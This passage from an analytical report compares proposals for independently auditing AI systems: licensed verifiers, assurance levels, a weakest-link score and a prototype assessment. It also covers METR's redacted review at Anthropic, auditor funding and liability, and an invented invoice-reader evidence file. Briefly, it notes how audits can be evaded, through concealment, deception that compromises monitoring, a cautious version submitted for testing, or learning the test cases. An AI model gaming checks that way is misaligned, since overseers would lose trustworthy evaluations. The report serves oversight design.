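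Defenders of self-assessment also point out that checks continue after the sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and data, test a system and order a provider to withdraw it. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). HSE's record also offers some support, since it has checked a large share of the registrations for new chemicals. But this took only about ten checks a year, and the EU may have far more high-risk AI systems to supervise.

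The argument from scarce capacity also weakens the argument that later checks will catch what self-assessment misses. The Omnibus cites the late establishment of national authorities, which are supposed to carry out those checks, as a reason for the postponement. These authorities will also depend on complaints, which work better for a car in a closed lane than for an applicant who never learns why they were rejected.

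Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus only postponed them. That concern is a reason to keep outside checks cheap, and checking a declared accuracy figure can be cheap. To check the CV tool's figure, an authority would need 300 Polish applications and a few recruiters for about a week.

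## Proposals for independent AI verifiers

The EU's notified bodies will check only some high-risk AI systems, and each provider chooses and hires the body that checks its system. Four papers propose other ways to organize outside checks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of licensed testing bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit for the companies that build the most capable models. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called Verification Coverage. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype assessment and tests it on two real systems.

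| | Licensed verifiers | Frontier AI auditing | Verification Coverage | Prototype assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the result covers | One version of a service, in stated uses | A company's safety and security practices | One use of a system by a named organization | How a team built one system, and how it turned out |
| Evidence | Developer's records, user's logs, verifier's own tests | Ranges from outside tests to continuous access | Documents showing that six safeguards exist | Interviews, data, code and models |
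| Who pays | Companies, through a compulsory common fund | Often the audited company for now, but someone else at high levels | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who licenses the assessor | A designation body, possibly outside government | An accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" | Not specified | No one yet |
| What voids the result | A new version or a different use | A material change in the system or company | Loss of any one safeguard | No set trigger, but assessors should return |

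### One service within a stated boundary

Kalkar and colleagues call their testing body an *independent verification organization*, or IVO. Its findings apply only within an *evaluation boundary*, which records the system's version, its permitted and excluded uses, its operating environment, its users, and anything the IVO did not examine. The findings don't carry over to a new version, country or group of users, so the Polish employer in the earlier example could not have relied on a test of German job applications.

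A check would go like this:

1. The verifier writes down the question, the methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins.
2. If the company refuses to hand over some of that evidence, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
3. The verifier reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess.
4. The company can dispute the findings or fix the faults. The verifier then retests the system and looks for new faults that the repairs caused.
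5. The company and the oversight body get the full report, and the public gets a short statement of the boundary, the result and its limits.

Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers then decide what to do about the findings. A license covers one category of work, so a body licensed to test AI classroom tutors isn't automatically allowed to test hacking tools.

The evaluation boundary closely resembles a validated domain, so this design is the most useful of the four for checking domain claims. But Kalkar and colleagues don't specifically ask the verifier to test what the system does outside the boundary. They also acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet.

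### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a well-tested model can become dangerous when someone connects it to new tools or removes a filter. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The conclusion can be negative, so a high level doesn't mean the company is safe.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
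|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Faults in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
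| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to cheat |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think the two highest levels were feasible yet and called their cost estimates very uncertain.

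The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for claims about domain or confidence. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. At AAL-1, a company could submit an unusually cautious version without the auditor noticing. But an auditor's opinion on a whole company doesn't show whether the model can read a particular hospital's records.

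### Six safeguards and the weakest one

Konrad and colleagues argue that authorities should approve a particular use of an AI system instead of the model in general. They would score each use on six components:

- *Domain Coverage:* the share of real use that falls inside the authorized domain, estimated from logs.
- *Verifier Strength:* whether there is a way to check the outputs.
- *Monitoring Maturity:* whether the operator can detect failures and drift after release.
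- *Accountability Clarity:* whether a named party is responsible.
- *Contestability:* whether affected people can get reasons and appeal.
- *Revocation Readiness:* whether there are preset triggers for withdrawing the system and a named person who acts on them.

Each component gets a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and a 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

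A system with five ones and a zero for monitoring averages 83 percent, but its overall score is 0, so it should not get approval. An overall score of 1 only allows an authority to consider the system. This scoring rule would be demanding for medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which the documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9 percent) included a forward-looking study of the device after sale.

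The minimum rule sensibly stops a company from making up for a missing alarm with good test scores. The yes-or-no scoring is cruder, because Domain Coverage is a share and Konrad and colleagues don't say how large it must be to earn a 1. None of the six components directly measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its results, although the paper calls its approach "calibrated verification".

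### A prototype and its first users

In the assessment by Kim and colleagues, an assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organization's leaders to the communities the system affects. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and grades each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring in use, on a four-step scale. The whole system then gets one of four ratings:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
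2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

Two of the researchers tried this on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four people at the firm, which had already retired its tool, and seven at the agency, which was still testing its own.

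The interviews revealed that managers at the firm had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a future user of the housing tool wanted to know how it would affect people but had no way to find out.

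That same user found the assessment far from their normal way of thinking and doubted that their answers had helped. They also thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. After a ten-minute presentation, six outside experts mostly found the method comprehensive and easy to learn, but one repeatedly called it too high-level and another thought it worked less well for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to such a check voluntarily.

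The trial is weak evidence that the method works. The team ran both pilots itself and recruited experts through its own contacts and their referrals. The team collected no data on how either system performed, so the pilots can't show whether an assessor would catch a false accuracy claim.

### Laws on outside verifiers

Several US states have already passed laws on such bodies. Kalkar and colleagues list these from 2026:

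- *California* lets organizations apply for official status as IVOs, but does not require any developer to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
- *Connecticut* set up a pilot with up to five IVOs that assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state.
- *Illinois* requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.
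- *Virginia* ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require checks every six months by verifiers that the Department of Commerce licenses.

Of these state laws, only Illinois's requires AI developers to have their work checked, and it doesn't cover everyday errors such as misread documents. Connecticut's pilot is better suited to testing claims about domain and confidence because it deals with particular systems and a wider range of harms.

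### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

Auditors often need information that companies want to keep secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied the pace of AI research at the company. Auditors checking whether a model stays within its domain or states its confidence correctly would face the same problem.

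According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. This access resembles what Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-2.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details might help its competitors move faster.

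The published benchmark analysis estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable calculations give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can therefore see some support for a speed-up, but have to trust METR on much of the rest. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

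A report without redactions isn't necessarily more informative. Two weeks earlier, METR had published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions. However, the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal.

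Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information confidential: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Both are legitimate, but a company that controls the redactions can also use them to hide embarrassing facts. Each of the four proposals has an answer to this:

- Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the oversight body and let the verifier report "insufficient evidence", so that withholding information never earns a pass.
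- Brundage and colleagues would let auditors read sensitive material in secure rooms and assume the worst if a company refuses access without good reason. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions.
- Konrad and colleagues would publish the scoring rules and keep only sensitive tests and private data secret.
- Kim and colleagues give a system their lowest rating if the assessor can't see enough.

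Sending the full report to an oversight body is the best of these answers, because it lets someone other than the company and its auditor check the redactions. Kim and colleagues' lowest rating, "inadequate access", is a weaker deterrent because a buyer might read it as a paperwork problem. A company with terrible results could therefore prefer that rating to an honest failure.

Secrecy should be a smaller obstacle for claims about domain and confidence, because a tester can check many of them from the system's inputs, outputs and logs.

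### Who pays the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues say that auditors whom companies choose and pay are like the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could go to another.

They would therefore make companies pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose the verifier and pay it for finishing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A company couldn't pick its own verifier, but could object to one because of a conflict of interest or missing qualifications.

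Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, and they want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other industries, one client can usually provide no more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least ten clients to stay within 10 percent, even if they all paid equal fees, and there may not be enough such companies. Brundage and colleagues call for progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026. Konrad and colleagues ask reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, while Kim and colleagues rely on the assessor being an outsider.

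The common fund deals with the problem most directly, but it needs a law to make companies pay. Without such a law, auditors can refuse money, as METR did with Anthropic. METR did accept free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. It has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

An unpaid auditor may still worry about being invited back, but there is some evidence of METR's independence in this case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

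### Protecting auditors from lawsuits

Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 for checking a system whose failure could cost customers $50 million. If the auditor were liable for the whole loss, a 1 percent chance of having to pay it would cancel out the fee. A company could also sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price. Auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking.

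Brundage and colleagues propose a limited *safe harbor*, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. That seems too generous, because careless auditors would still be protected.

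According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut also lets companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. Konrad and colleagues want a named party to remain responsible for each use of a system, which would help prevent a liability gap but doesn't protect auditors. Kim and colleagues offer no answer on liability.

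### Box-ticking and too few testers

Companies given a checklist may be tempted to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. Brundage and colleagues would set the goals and let auditors choose their methods. An oversight body could then have a second auditor repeat some of the work. Kalkar and colleagues want evidence that each test method measures what it is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues suggest publishing reports regularly, so that a company's reputation depends on them.

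Repeating audits is the most convincing remedy, since a second auditor can discover that the first one only read the paperwork. Verification Coverage's minimum rule prevents a company from skipping a safeguard, but the company could still score 1 for monitoring with a well-written plan and an alarm that misses half the cases where the system leaves its validated domain.

Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified evaluators are scarce and often share friends, colleagues and opinions with the staff of the companies they check. They propose professional certificates and proficiency tests, some hidden in routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. Brundage and colleagues would train academics and let specialists work under a lead auditor. Konrad and colleagues would have evaluators look only for failures they are competent to detect. Kim and colleagues suggest that organizations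 with little money get their assessment early, when mistakes are cheaper to fix.

None of this will produce many experienced auditors by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. The shortage should be less severe for ordinary business systems. Finding hidden dangerous abilities in a frontier model takes rare skills, but many office workers can tell whether a program read an invoice correctly.

### Systems that change after the check

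Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. Even an AAL-1 audit takes weeks to a few months, so a company could replace the model before the auditor finishes.

Kalkar and colleagues would require a new review for each new version and continued monitoring in between. Brundage and colleagues propose a certificate that states the conditions it depends on and automatically becomes invalid if one of them changes. In their plan, slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, would be reviewed once or twice a year, while software would monitor the system's behavior continuously. Konrad and colleagues require preset triggers for withdrawal, and Kim and colleagues want assessors to return at several stages.

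Automatic expiry is the safest rule, but it could leave a frequently updated system without a valid certificate most of the time. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new audit. For a narrow system, a tester can avoid much of the delay by keeping a set of labeled cases and running each new version on them. The tester has to replace the cases periodically, because a developer can gradually learn what they contain.

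### An evidence file for a document reader

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could prove false. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, which has no settled measurements. Claims about a system's validated domain and confidence are easier to make precise.

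The following example file describes an invented system and uses invented figures. The system reads scanned invoices and reports the amount due, along with its confidence. If it classifies a document as unsuitable, it passes it to a clerk.

| Item | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Domain statement | Version 3.2. Printed English invoices, scanned at 300 dots per inch or more. Between 200 and 300, stated confidence may not exceed 80%. Below 200, or with handwriting, a clerk takes over. | Kalkar and colleagues, Konrad and colleagues |
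| Samples held by the tester | 1,000 documents inside the domain, 500 near the boundary and 500 outside, all unseen by the developer | Brundage and colleagues for private tests; the OECD for the three situations |
| Missed crossings | 30 of 500 (6%) | EASA asks for input monitoring but not for this rate |
| Calibration in each regime | Accuracy and stated confidence, compared separately | Kalai and colleagues for the comparison, but not for the split by regime |
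| Abstention rate | 5% inside, 30% near, 94% outside | The IDx-DR trial, which counted patients without a result |
| Logs | Version, scan quality, confidence, answer and any correction for each document | Kalkar and colleagues; Article 12 of the EU AI Act |
| Triggers for re-testing | A new version or scanner; more than 12% of a month's documents passed to clerks; a gap of over 3 points between confidence and accuracy in 300 checked answers | Brundage and colleagues and Konrad and colleagues for triggers, but not for these numbers |

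None of the four proposals specifically includes the rate of missed crossings, calibration in each regime or the abstention rate. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also offer general support for the logs by including auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents.

The tester's results might look like this:

| | Inside | Near the boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
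| Passed to a clerk | 50 | 150 | 470 |
| Answered | 950 | 350 | 30 |
| Right answers | 922 (97%) | 276 (79%) | 12 (40%) |
| Average stated confidence | 97% | 78% | 91% |

The system's confidence is accurate inside the domain and near the boundary. But when a document from outside the domain goes undetected, the system reports 91 percent confidence and is right only 40 percent of the time. Thirty answers are too few to measure that accuracy precisely, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

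How much this matters depends on the documents the company receives. Suppose it gets 9,000 documents inside the domain, 800 near the boundary and 200 outside it in a month. At the tested rates, about 12 of the outside documents would go undetected, and the system would misread about 7 of those.

The system would also pass about 878 documents to clerks, of which only 188 would come from outside the domain. Counting every handover as outside the domain would give a Domain Coverage of 91 percent, when the true figure is 98 percent. Anyone interpreting the logs therefore needs the tested error rates.

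Handovers would normally be about 9 percent of documents. They would pass the 12 percent trigger if the share of documents outside the domain rose from 2 percent to about 6 percent. However, this trigger works only for changes that the system detects. A new supplier might send clear English invoices that write 1,250 euros as "1.250,00". The system would read this as 1.25 and answer confidently because the scans look normal.

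The check of 300 answers is meant to catch such cases, and it would very probably find the mistake if 1 percent of all answers contained it. But a single mistake wouldn't create a 3-point gap, so the company should also re-test whenever a clerk finds a new kind of error.

At one minute per document, labeling the 2,000 test documents takes about 33 hours. The tester also needs some access to the company's live system to confirm that customers use version 3.2.

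Even with this file complete, the system would score 0 on Verification Coverage if suppliers could not dispute a wrong payment. The company could fix that by putting a clerk's phone number on every payment notice and recording how each complaint ends.
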